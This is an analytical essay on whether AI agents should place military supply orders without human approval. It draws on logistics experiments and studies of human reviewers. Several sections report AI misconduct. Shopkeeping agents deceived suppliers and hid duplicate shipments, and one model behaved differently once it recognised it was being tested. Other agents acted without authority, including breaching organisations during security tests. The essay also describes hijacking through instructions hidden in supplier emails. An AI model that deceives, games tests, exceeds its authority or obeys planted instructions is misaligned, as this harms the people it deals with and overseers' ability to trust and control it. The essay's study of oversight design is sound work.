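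Giving agents more information had mixed effects. Every model did better when it could see current customer demand, with savings of 7 to 38 per cent. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of it helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the stronger models did worse with it than with current demand alone. Showing agents other players' stock often made the swings larger. People seem to respond differently. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which sharing stock information reduced the bullwhip effect but did not end it. An army should therefore be wary of giving an agent every database its planners find useful.

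The wording of an agent's instructions also affects its performance, perhaps more than the paper suggests. When the researchers changed the goal from minimizing "total costs" to minimizing a weighted average of the costs of stock and unfilled orders, the older models improved by a third or more. The main text describes the effect on advanced models as negligible, but the appendix shows GPT-5 mini's costs rising by 22 per cent and Qwen's by 70 per cent. Changing one sentence of an ordering agent's instructions may therefore create a system that nobody has tested.

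### Agents that run a shop

Running a shop is closer to what a military ordering agent would do, because the agent has to find suppliers, negotiate, pay and remember what it has bought. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers online, orders by email and moves stock into the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or swap the goods, deliveries run late, and even a trusted supplier can go out of business. The score is the final bank balance.

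In late September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. The best agent therefore earned about a quarter of what a skilled person might, although no person is reported to have played out the year. The record has been rising by about $822 a month. If that rate holds, agents would need almost five more years to reach $63,000.

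A newer model can perform worse than the one it replaces. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made an average of $9,235 in tests, less than the $11,182 that the older Opus 5 had made. An army that switched to each new model on release, as the Pentagon's AI strategy encourages, might get an agent that is worse at buying.

All three models in those tests deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 had earlier invented rival bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. These agents had been told that only the bank balance counted. A military unit that judged its agent only on how many trucks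 were running would create a similar incentive. If the agent hid duplicate shipments, the stock records would be wrong for everyone else.

*AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, relays Andon Labs' account of how Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 worked out that it was in a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices and finished twelfth. If a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, its score is a poor guide to what it will order for a real workshop, where it could be bolder or more careful.

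Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna, based on Claude, has a corporate card. Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*, citing *Time*, reports that the shop's bank balance fell from $100,000 to $61,186 in five months. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop is "down $62,000", which may confuse the money left with the money lost. It also gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. That is nearly all of the fall *Time* reported, so the agent's trading may have been less disastrous than the headline loss suggests.

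Luna mostly failed by losing track of information and not acting on its own. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave repeated warnings and extra training for months, but went no further until Andon Labs asked it to look up its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, says AI agents still often fail to act without a direct prompt (The Free Press Journal, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). If a supply agent failed this way, it would not order alternators when they were needed, and the approver would have no order to check, as with the F-35's lost parts.

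The best-known earlier trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an office shop run by a Claude agent. In the first phase the agent lost money, including on tungsten cubes. In the second, with newer models and better tools, it mostly made a profit. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting. A person checked every purchase because the agent never had access to a payment interface, so the trial is evidence about an agent whose purchases needed human approval.

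Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second AI agent that had to approve its financial decisions. The manager refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared its blind spots. Together with the failure of voting in the Beer Game, this is fairly good evidence against using a second copy of a model to approve the first copy's decisions.

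### Four ways to get an order wrong

A wrong order can have four quite different causes, and fixing one does little for the others.

| Cause | The alternator order | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | The records show 2 in stock when there are 14, so the agent orders 12 | The count or the sensor |
| Bad forecast | The records are right, but the agent expects a hard month's breakdowns to continue all year | The forecasting method |
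| Bad decision from good data | The agent can see that 12 are already on the way, and orders 12 more | The model, or the limits on its orders |
| Action beyond authority | The unit needs 12, and the agent buys them from a dealer without anyone's authority | The agent's permissions |

The experiments cover these very unevenly. In the Beer Game the agents always had correct records, so it doesn't test how they handle bad data. The runs with constant demand come close to isolating bad decisions, because the agents had no change in customer demand to forecast. These runs are the clearest evidence that a model can order badly even with the right figures.

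A better model would not by itself fix bad data. Even a perfectly rational system could have ordered the wrong amount of oil for the battalion, because the meter read double. Unlike a simple reorder rule, an agent might notice that the trucks had not driven any further than usual. That would be an advantage, but none of these experiments measured it.

The fourth cause is different because the order may be a good one but break a rule. In Project Vend, after a report of shoplifting, the agent offered a staff member a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum. The agent and its manager were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until someone pointed out that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. In both cases, a person who happened to know the relevant rule stopped the mistake.

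Agents have gone beyond their authority in more serious ways. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) found that its agents had probably carried out an attack that month on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither case involved supplies, but both show that telling an agent what it is for is a weak substitute for permissions that stop it doing anything else.

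### What an enemy could do

Most of the errors so far are accidents, but Richard and colleagues list manipulation by an adversary among the reasons military command is a demanding setting for agents, and supply is open to the same manipulation.

An enemy who could falsify sensor readings could gain by making stock look either too low or too high. Low readings would draw scarce oil away from units that need it and put unnecessary trucks on dangerous roads. High readings might be worse, because the software would order nothing and the unit would not discover the shortage until it ran out. The bullwhip effect also helps the attacker, because a modest false rise in demand at the bottom of the supply chain can become a large order at the top. The false rise also stays in the demand history that later forecasts use.

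AI agents have a weakness that older reorder software does not. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of text, so it may follow instructions that someone has hidden in a supplier's email or a catalogue entry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this agent hijacking. In January 2025 it reported that newly designed attacks succeeded against one agent 81 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for the strongest older attack in the same test. Current models may resist such attacks better, but attackers also improve their methods.

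Sometimes a plain lie is enough to mislead an agent. A member of Anthropic's staff told the AI agent running the office shop that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for its manager, and the agent accepted this without evidence. An enemy intelligence service would have more patience than staff who were only playing, and better reasons to lie. A spending limit would contain the damage, and a second, independent source of data would make false readings harder to pass off, but neither would help much against a lie that led the agent to order slightly too little for months.

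Correct orders can also do harm if the enemy can see them. American joint doctrine on operations security has long listed requests for unusual volumes of supplies by a particular date among the signs of a coming operation. A unit that suddenly orders bridging equipment, cold-weather clothing and three times its usual fuel has largely revealed its plans. An agent could increase this risk by predictably ordering as soon as a plan enters its database, or reduce it if told to spread orders out or keep routine ones going as cover. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept for the sake of secrecy, and an agent that minimizes cost has no reason to weigh that tradeoff.

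### What the simulations leave out

Vending-Bench includes suppliers that cheat the agent for money, but none that try to stop its trucks. In the Beer Game, goods always arrive on time if the supplier has them, so an agent can safely count goods in transit as stock it will soon have. In a war, that assumption fails when the stock matters most, because the enemy can attack suppliers and convoys.

The Beer Game's penalty for running short is also too low for military supply. At $1 a week for a missing case and $0.50 for a spare one, the cheapest policy under uncertain demand accepts a one-in-three chance of running short in any given week. The battalion's oil calculation aimed for about one in twenty over each lead time, and a field hospital would want a much lower risk than that for blood. An agent that learned to order under the Beer Game's costs would accept far too many shortages.

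Communications keep working in these tests. A real unit may lose contact for days, and its agent would then have to act on old figures. The agent might also repeat an order for 12 alternators because it had received no reply, and if both messages got through, it would have ordered 24.

The Beer Game also leaves out rationing, which is a more serious omission. It has one chain with one customer at each level, so no two units ever compete for the same stock. Suppose a depot has 60 alternators, three battalions need 30 each, and the depot shares them out in proportion to requests. If each battalion requests 30, each gets 20. If one battalion's agent requests 60 instead, it gets 30 and the others get 15 each. Long and colleagues list inflated requests like this among the known causes of the bullwhip effect in human supply chains. An agent whose only goal is to keep its own unit supplied has a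 strong incentive to inflate its requests, and there is little reason to expect it to hold back, given the shopkeeping models that lied to suppliers for profit.

Finally, the simulations cover goods that sell every week, whereas many military parts fail only once in several years. The Qwen model was trained on demand averaging at least 5 cases a week. If a unit needs a part at random, on average once every two years, the chance of recording no demand in two years, the minimum history that DoD's manual recommends, is e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent. Over five years, the chance is about 8 per cent. An agent that had only those records would reasonably stop stocking the part, even though an experienced mechanic might know that the vehicle can't move without it.

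## Does human approval catch bad orders?

No public study appears to have put bad supply orders in a military approver's queue and counted how many were approved, so the evidence has to come from similar work. People who know something the software doesn't can improve its decisions, but in the shops and factories studied, staff also changed many decisions that were fine. Studies of military decisions have looked more at the opposite fault, accepting a machine's answer too easily.

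### Shops that let staff overrule the software

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes the closest test, which took place at a car-parts retailer. The retailer's software picked out products to remove from particular stores, but its merchants, who decide what each store stocks, could keep them. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15 per cent of stores and the merchants in the rest. Because the stores were chosen at random, the difference in profit should reflect the merchants' decisions.

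The merchants' overrides cut profitability by 5.77 per cent. The merchants did worse than the software on mature and declining products and better on products whose sales were still growing. Their advantage on a growing product was roughly three times their disadvantage on a mature or declining one, but growing products seem to have made up only about a tenth of the cases.

Merchants may judge orders for new products better than software does, probably because a new product has little sales history, while a merchant may know why customers want it. An army might see the same pattern with trucks. Its mechanics could know that a new truck's alternators fail in dust long before the failures appear in the records, but the software may well do better with a truck that has ten years of records.

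The 5.77 per cent figure doesn't apply to an army, where running out of a part may mean losing the use of a truck rather than the profit on a sale. Keeping slow-selling parts looks wasteful in a retailer's accounts, but a quartermaster may be right to do it.

Store managers who changed the software's orders had a better record in van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, which covers 19,417 product-store combinations in five supermarkets. They regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The managers seem to have improved on the software by considering the cost of handling goods inside the store and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the software ignored.

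The researchers then wrote a rule that copied the managers' habits. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did while holding about the same stock. If a supply sergeant always moves deliveries away from the day when everyone is on the firing range, software can learn to do that. But the rule came from records of people overruling the software, and an army that removed its approvers from the start would have no such records.

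### Cutting the order after running out

*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* describes a predictable mistake that staff make. Suppose a shop sells six ready meals by noon and runs out. The software estimates that ten customers wanted one and proposes a larger order. The person checking the order sees six sales, thinks the proposal is too high and cuts it. The researchers call this censorship bias, because the empty shelf hides part of the demand.

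*Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* covers 20,787 ordering decisions on packaged meat and ready meals in three stores of a European chain. When staff cut an order within a week of running out, the predicted chance of running out again was 37 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when they cut an order at other times.

Most cuts did not cause a product to run out. In two other stores, staff cut 842 orders, and the product then ran out 154 times. The researchers simulated what would have happened if the software had blocked some of the cuts.

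| Cuts that the software blocks | Number blocked | Stockouts addressed, out of 154 | Change in profit | Change in cost of holding stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller than average | 549 | 111 | +0.60% | +4.10% |
| Larger than average | 293 | 43 | +1.34% | +3.58% |
| Within a week of a stockout | 128 | 51 | +1.05% | +1.02% |

Profit per item was about four times the cost of holding it, so a 1 per cent rise in profit would offset a rise of about 4 per cent in holding costs. By that measure, blocking the small cuts would have lost money, while blocking the cuts made soon after a stockout would have gained about four times what it cost. Blocking only those later cuts would still have let staff make 85 per cent of their cuts, so a manager who knew that demand was about to fall could usually have acted on it.

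The researchers warn that people may be more careful with spare parts and medical supplies, where running out matters more. Military records also help, because a requisition that the depot can't fill stays on record as unmet demand. But a mechanic who finds the shelf empty may take an alternator from a broken truck without submitting a requisition. The sergeant would then see a misleadingly low demand figure, as the supermarket staff did.

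### What people do to forecasts

Many companies let planners change the software's forecast before it turns into orders. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. On average across the companies, staff adjusted 75 per cent of the forecasts.

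At the three companies other than the retailer, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by a modest 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because a planner needs a good reason to risk one, while small ones made little difference or did harm. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, more than a third of which went in the wrong direction. If these companies had allowed only downward changes, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the full academic study of the same companies, reports the same pattern and attributes it to a general bias towards optimism.

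Supply officers have less reason to be optimistic about demand, but fear of a shortage could still lead them to raise their numbers. When the retailer's forecasters adjusted forecasts upward, they raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin found that the forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, rather than the most likely demand.

In the battalion's oil calculation, the reorder point of 210 units already includes about 30 units of safety stock. If a cautious officer raises the forecast from 20 units a day to 22 "to be safe", expected use over the nine-day lead time rises by 18 units. The battalion would then hold a second safety margin that does not appear as one in its records.

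Later work is less encouraging. In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to react to irrelevant cues. This weakens the main argument for keeping a person in the process, that the person knows things the software doesn't. The argument could still hold for military supply, because a sergeant may know much more about the trucks than an office planner knows about the customers.

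All of these studies measure whether people improve decisions on average, but an army may want human approval mainly to stop rare disasters. A sergeant who makes routine orders slightly worse but stops an order for 12,000 alternators could still be worth having. Averages over tens of thousands of ordinary forecasts are weak evidence of whether people can catch such orders.

### Trusting the machine too much

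Automation bias can lead a person to follow a bad recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes in a simulated flying task. People working with a reliable but imperfect automated aid monitored the instruments less well than people with no aid, and some followed the aid when accurate instruments contradicted it.

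In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested whether people trust AI too much when making a military decision. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with suggestions from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

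If supply staff behave the same way, a half-day course on a new ordering agent might teach a sergeant enough to trust it but too little to know when it fails. The experiment can't establish that, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not train anyone. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the public with people at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The military group was less susceptible to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and argues that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. The results are encouraging for armies, but taking part in an experiment at an academy is very different from approving a queue of parts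 orders at the end of a shift.

The same paper points out that an armed force may rely on a flawed system because its senior leaders decided to, even if the operators have no particular bias. A similar situation contributed to the Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both of its crew. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

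The British Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the system's criteria for that class were too broad. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so it had a poor view of the wider air situation. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft.

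The crew approved a wrong answer that they had almost no means of checking. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the system's software. It called for more operator involvement and control. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to cause a tragedy.

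Wood and colleagues' warning about comparing different military systems applies here. A Patriot crew that wrongly holds fire may die within a minute, while a sergeant who wrongly holds an order for alternators usually causes only a delay and can telephone the workshop before deciding. The pressure to agree with the machine should therefore be weaker in supply.

The crew's lack of independent information applies much more directly to supply orders. An approver who sees only the faulty oil meter's reading is in the same position as a crew that sees only the word "missile" on a screen. The board's point about volume also applies. DLA reports 10,000 automated orders a day, so an error that occurs once in 100,000 orders would happen about every ten days.

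### People who supervise AI agents

The best figures on people approving AI agents' actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks users for permission before steps such as changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approve 93 per cent of these requests.

A 93 per cent approval rate does not prove that users approve requests without reading them. If 95 per cent of the requests were harmless, a user who approved 93 per cent would have rejected some harmless ones. To judge how well users review requests, Anthropic would need to know how many harmful ones they approved.

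The company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, or roughly from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision.

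This may be sensible for programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A sergeant who did the same would have to interrupt before the depot shipped the alternators. Anthropic's figures also come from people who chose to use the product and could see its work immediately, while a supply approver may wait weeks to learn whether an order was right.

Richard and colleagues also point out that people can adjust their trust in a system only if they have a stable record of its performance. A sergeant might take six months to learn that an agent orders too many tyres after a road march, and then a new model could replace it and make different mistakes. Delegation also adds to the sergeant's workload, because one agent may hand tasks to other agents that the sergeant has never dealt with.

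### What forty-two people could check in two minutes

At two minutes per order, reviewing DLA's 10,000 daily orders would take about 333 hours a day, or 42 people reviewing about 240 orders each.

Nobody can work like that all day. If each person spent six and a half hours a day on reviews, DLA would need about 51 reviewers on duty each weekday. To cover leave and training, it would have to employ about 61, assuming that orders arrive on 260 weekdays a year and each person works 220 of them. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, the reviews would cost about $6.1 million a year, or roughly $2.35 an order. If each bad order wasted $1,000, the reviews would pay for themselves by stopping one order in about 425.

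Delaying a good order has a downside too. Suppose that one order in 200 is bad, and that reviewers catch 60 per cent of bad orders but wrongly hold 2 per cent of good ones. On a normal day of 10,000 orders, they would stop 30 bad orders and hold 199 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends mostly on how long held orders wait. A hold of less than an hour hardly matters for a part that takes months to arrive.

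In two minutes, a reviewer could compare the quantity with earlier orders, look for a duplicate, check the price against the last one paid, and notice that a unit with no tanks has ordered a tank engine. Ordinary software could also do most of those checks, and would do them the same way all day. A person would be better at noticing something strange that nobody had written a rule for.

A reviewer would probably approve the battalion's false oil order. They might notice that 290 units is more than the usual 200 or so, see that recorded use has doubled, and conclude that the larger order makes sense. To find the real fault, they would have to ask how far the trucks had driven or have someone look in the tank, which takes longer than two minutes.

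Some companies have given reviewers even less time. At the retailer Fildes and Goodwin studied, four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 forecasts a week, which allows about 22 seconds for each in a 40-hour week. They coped by adjusting only about 8 per cent. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people at review meetings adjust more of the forecasts they see early on and approve the later ones with little scrutiny. That is only an anecdote, but an army could easily check whether its approvers refuse fewer orders in the afternoon.

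Ten minutes per order would allow a phone call in some cases, but it would require about 208 people working full eight-hour shifts, not counting breaks or leave.

### Before the order, after it, or only when something looks odd

An army can instead concentrate its reviewers' time on fewer orders, or review orders after the software has sent them.

| Method | Mistakes it can catch | Mistakes it tends to miss | If reviewers fall behind |
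|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval of every order | Visible one-off mistakes, before they cost anything | Plausible orders based on bad data | Orders wait |
| Timed veto | The same mistakes, if someone looks in time | Anything that arrives while the reviewer is busy or away | Orders go out unread |
| Random sampling after the order | Faults that recur in many orders | A single disaster outside the sample | Faults last longer |
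| Review of exceptions | Orders that break a limit someone has set | Bad orders that stay inside every limit | Flagged orders wait and the rest go out |

If a sergeant reviews only 180 of the day's 240 orders, the other 60 wait under prior approval, but they go out unread under a timed veto, which lets an order proceed unless someone blocks it before a deadline.

Sampling gives the reviewer time to investigate each order. If a wrong price rule affects one order in a hundred, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected order (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). At 20 minutes an order, one person could check the sample in 100 hours, or two and a half weeks. Sampling would probably miss a single order for 12,000 alternators, because a reviewer who checks 5 per cent of orders has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. The reviewer must also recognise the fault and report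 it, which DLA's price reviewers in Columbus failed to do.

Exception review is the only one of the four that can easily catch a mistake spread over several orders. If three agents each order 12 alternators for the same workshop, each order looks normal to the person who approves it, but software that adds up the open orders would flag the third. However, someone has to think of the limit first. A cap of 300 units would let the false oil order through, while a rule that compared oil use with distance driven would stop it.

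Somebody has to check the stock itself to catch orders that the agent should have placed but didn't. For example, they could count a few shelves every week and ask why the empty ones have no order outstanding.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs information that did not come from the agent. If the agent writes in its summary that the battalion has doubled its oil use, a sergeant who reads only the summary cannot check the claim. The screen should also show the distance the trucks have driven, the date of the last physical count and any orders already on the way. The supermarket managers improved on their software because they worked in the stores and could see costs that the software left out.

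The approver also needs enough time to use that information, and the authority to refuse. An approver whose commander complains about every held order will soon stop holding them. The supermarket chain in the study of ready meals handled this fairly well. Its staff could change any order, with no budget limit. They earned a fixed salary and a bonus based on the store's annual profit, so nobody gained by agreeing with the software or by overruling it for show.

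Finally, approvers need to find out whether they were right. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did this effectively. A sergeant who refuses an order should have to write down why, and should hear later whether the unit ran short. The car-parts retailer learned what its merchants' overrides cost only by running an experiment. An army could run a similar one on cheap routine parts by letting a random share of orders skip approval and comparing the shortages and surpluses with those from orders that were reviewed.

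Disastrous orders are rare, so it is hard to measure how well approvers catch them. Airport security has the same problem with X-ray operators, who may go years without seeing a real bomb, so the machines sometimes insert images of fake ones to test them. A supply command could plant a few false orders in the queue each week, such as a duplicate or an order for ten times the usual quantity, and automatically block any that were approved. After a few months it would know what proportion its approvers caught, and whether they caught fewer at the end of a shift.

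## Which orders should need a person's approval?

Suppose a command has planted false orders in its queue for a few months and found that its approvers catch half of them. It still has to decide which orders are worth delaying for a check that misses half the false ones. The answer depends mainly on how much harm a wrong order would do and how long correct orders would have to wait, but some decisions belong to a commander or a contracting officer regardless of these factors.

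### Arguments for letting orders go

The usual argument for dropping approvals is speed. Lieutenant General Chris Mohan, the head of Army Materiel Command, told a logistics forum that the people who supply the Army need to go faster (Gully, 2026, *Army Senior Sustainer urges speed, innovation*). Mohan was asking officers and companies to find solutions more quickly, which is a broader demand than dropping approvals. Martin (2025) comes closer to dropping them in *Modernizing Defense Logistics*, a paper written under contract for DLA. Martin expects AI agents to manage stock "within predefined parameters" and without constant human intervention. In one example, an enemy threat blocks an aircraft's route to a refuelling site, sensors send it to another site, and that site's system signals DLA to increase the fuel there.

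The aircraft can't wait for approval, but it will probably take fuel that is already at the second site. The signal to the Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) concerns later supplies, and an hour's delay to those will seldom matter unless the site is nearly out of fuel. Prediction further weakens the argument that approval takes too long, because if software predicts a shortage ten days ahead, a person has time to review the order. DLA reports that Brigadier General Kevin Cotman, who commands its distribution organisation, told a panel that he sees AI as a way to act before demand surges instead of reacting late.

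The volume of orders is a better argument against having a person approve every one. In a sponsored article on FedScoop, Allan Day, a retired major general and former director of operations at DLA, recalled about 89,000 orders coming in each day. Day now works for Salesforce, which sells AI agents, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the volume would matter even if his figure is somewhat high. At two minutes an order, DLA would need about 371 people working eight-hour days to approve them all.

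It would be much easier for the units that send the orders to approve them. If 5,000 units sent those 89,000 orders, each unit's approver would see about 18 a day, which would take about 36 minutes. The volume of orders is therefore a strong argument against a central review desk but a fairly weak one against having a sergeant check one workshop's orders.

DLA said it used PACE, software that awarded contracts without human involvement, because it was short of staff. Martin likewise expects bots to take over tedious administrative work. But a bot can fill in the form, look up the last price and check for duplicates, then leave the decision to a person. That preparation may account for most of the staff time saved.

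The hardest case is a unit that loses contact with its headquarters. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Major Charlie Phelps, a Special Forces officer, imagines a platoon on the Philippine coast with one case of rations left and radios almost out of power. The Patriot battery it protects has two interceptors. A unit like that could run out of ammunition while an approver waits for a better connection.

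However, removing approval does little for a platoon whose radio is dead, because its agent can't send the order either. It does help if the unit can send a short message but can't receive a reply, or if it can draw on a store within reach. Even in Phelps's fictional war, a warrant officer in Australia authorises the deliveries and stays ready to intervene. Phelps also warns that "an overreliance on unproven technology is not a strategy".

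### Arguments for keeping a person

The most common objection to unapproved orders concerns accountability. The Defense Logistics Agency says responsible AI emphasises human oversight. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) calls for every instruction that a military agent processes to be traceable to an authenticated source in the chain of command, with a full log for later audit.

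An army can satisfy both demands without having a person approve each order. A named officer could set an agent's limits, take responsibility for them and read the log. This works less well for an AI agent than for a reorder rule, because the officer would be responsible for choices they could not have foreseen.

The need to spend public money well is an argument both for and against human approval. Martin believes that agents with current price data would spend taxpayers' money better. But PACE's single price margin allowed far more excess spending on a large purchase than on a small one, so the case for human approval is much stronger for large purchases.

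The danger to convoys is harder to address with a better setting. In *Moving With Less Exposure*, Solis (2026) calls the last stretch of a supply route one of the most dangerous parts, because the enemy can watch a predictable road and attack the crews. He argues that removing the crew would let a commander decide to resupply without accepting the same risk to soldiers. He describes a ground vehicle that turns away from a threat and cues a drone to make the delivery, without waiting for a commander. Phelps agrees that commanders can take greater chances with machines than with people.

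Both are right about the drivers, but neither gives casualty figures or trial results for such a system. Soldiers at the destination still have to meet the vehicle and unload it, and its arrival may show the enemy where they are. The enemy may also destroy ammunition that another unit needed. An army could reasonably require less approval for an uncrewed trip than for a crewed one, but it would still need someone to decide when the cargo is too scarce to risk.

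Finally, when there isn't enough for everyone, somebody has to decide who goes short. *The Army doesn’t need better logistics AI. It needs better decision architecture* (Waller, 2026) treats who has the right to trigger replenishment as the central problem. Waller, a professor of supply chain management, imagines a brigade spread over 200 kilometres. Fuel use jumps, two battalions send emergency requests independently, and the theatre headquarters has only part of the information. The emergency deliveries tie up scarce aircraft and trucks and make the whole force easier to spot.

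Waller wants to move the decision up to a supply cell that sees consumption across the force and follows rules agreed beforehand. He borrows the idea from vendor-managed inventory, in which a supplier decides when to restock its customers. A central cell has the least information when the network fails, so he would also let forward units act on their own within set limits. His evidence comes from retail, where companies don't have to deal with jamming.

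Paddock and Kilbride expect sensors to preserve commanders' freedom of action by making supply more accurate. Accuracy would help, but it doesn't determine which units should be supplied first. Even with a perfect count, a depot with 60 alternators can't fully supply three battalions that need 30 each. A general may want one battalion to receive everything because it attacks tomorrow, and may not have entered that priority in the supply system.

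### When should an agent call a person?

An agent can send some orders itself and refer the rest. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a general textbook on AI agents, gives this rule for referring, or "escalating", an action to a person:

Escalate if s < τ, or the action is irreversible, or cost > B

s is the estimated chance that the action will succeed, τ is the lowest chance the owner will accept, and B is the most the agent may spend by itself. Any one of the conditions is enough.

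Suppose the workshop sets τ at 90 per cent and B at $5,000. Its agent is 97 per cent sure that the unit needs twelve alternators, which cost $4,800. The agent can send a requisition on its own, because the unit can still cancel it. If the depots are empty and the agent would have to buy from a dealer, it must ask a person first, because Roitman lists purchases as irreversible.

Requiring a person to approve every irreversible order could bring back a great deal of human work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample policy that sends all orders and payments to review, whatever their value, because it treats them as irreversible. *Think Before You Act* (2026) would require human confirmation of an irreversible action even if it appears to follow all the rules. If the Defense Logistics Agency adopted either policy, people would have to approve thousands of small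 purchases that software now makes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* acknowledges that its policy would create queues for review.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" by reflex. Its design sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Software blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. This suits supplies better than a blanket rule on irreversible actions, because some irreversible losses are trivial, such as washers a unit has already used.

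The *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* policy forbids any irreversible action when the instruction comes from a document the agent has retrieved, and requires review even if the instruction is only to read data. This rule is worth copying because it would block an instruction to buy 1,000 alternators hidden in a supplier's email, even if nobody noticed it. The software would need to distinguish such an instruction from ordinary information in the email, such as a new price, which may be difficult.

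The weakest part of Roitman's rule is the estimate of success, at least if it comes from the agent. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on recorded human decisions, including whether guests cancelled hotel bookings and whether lenders approved loans. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or refer the case to a person.

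If an agent accurately estimates its chance of being right, the cheapest policy is to refer a decision to a person whenever that chance is below 1 − (cost of referral ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a referral, the threshold is 75 per cent. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time should then refer the decision, but it will act without approval if it estimates its accuracy at 80 per cent.

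The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66 per cent. On average, GPT-5 mini estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent, close to the actual 78 per cent. But an army that checked only that average would have missed that the model underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one toxic-comment condition.

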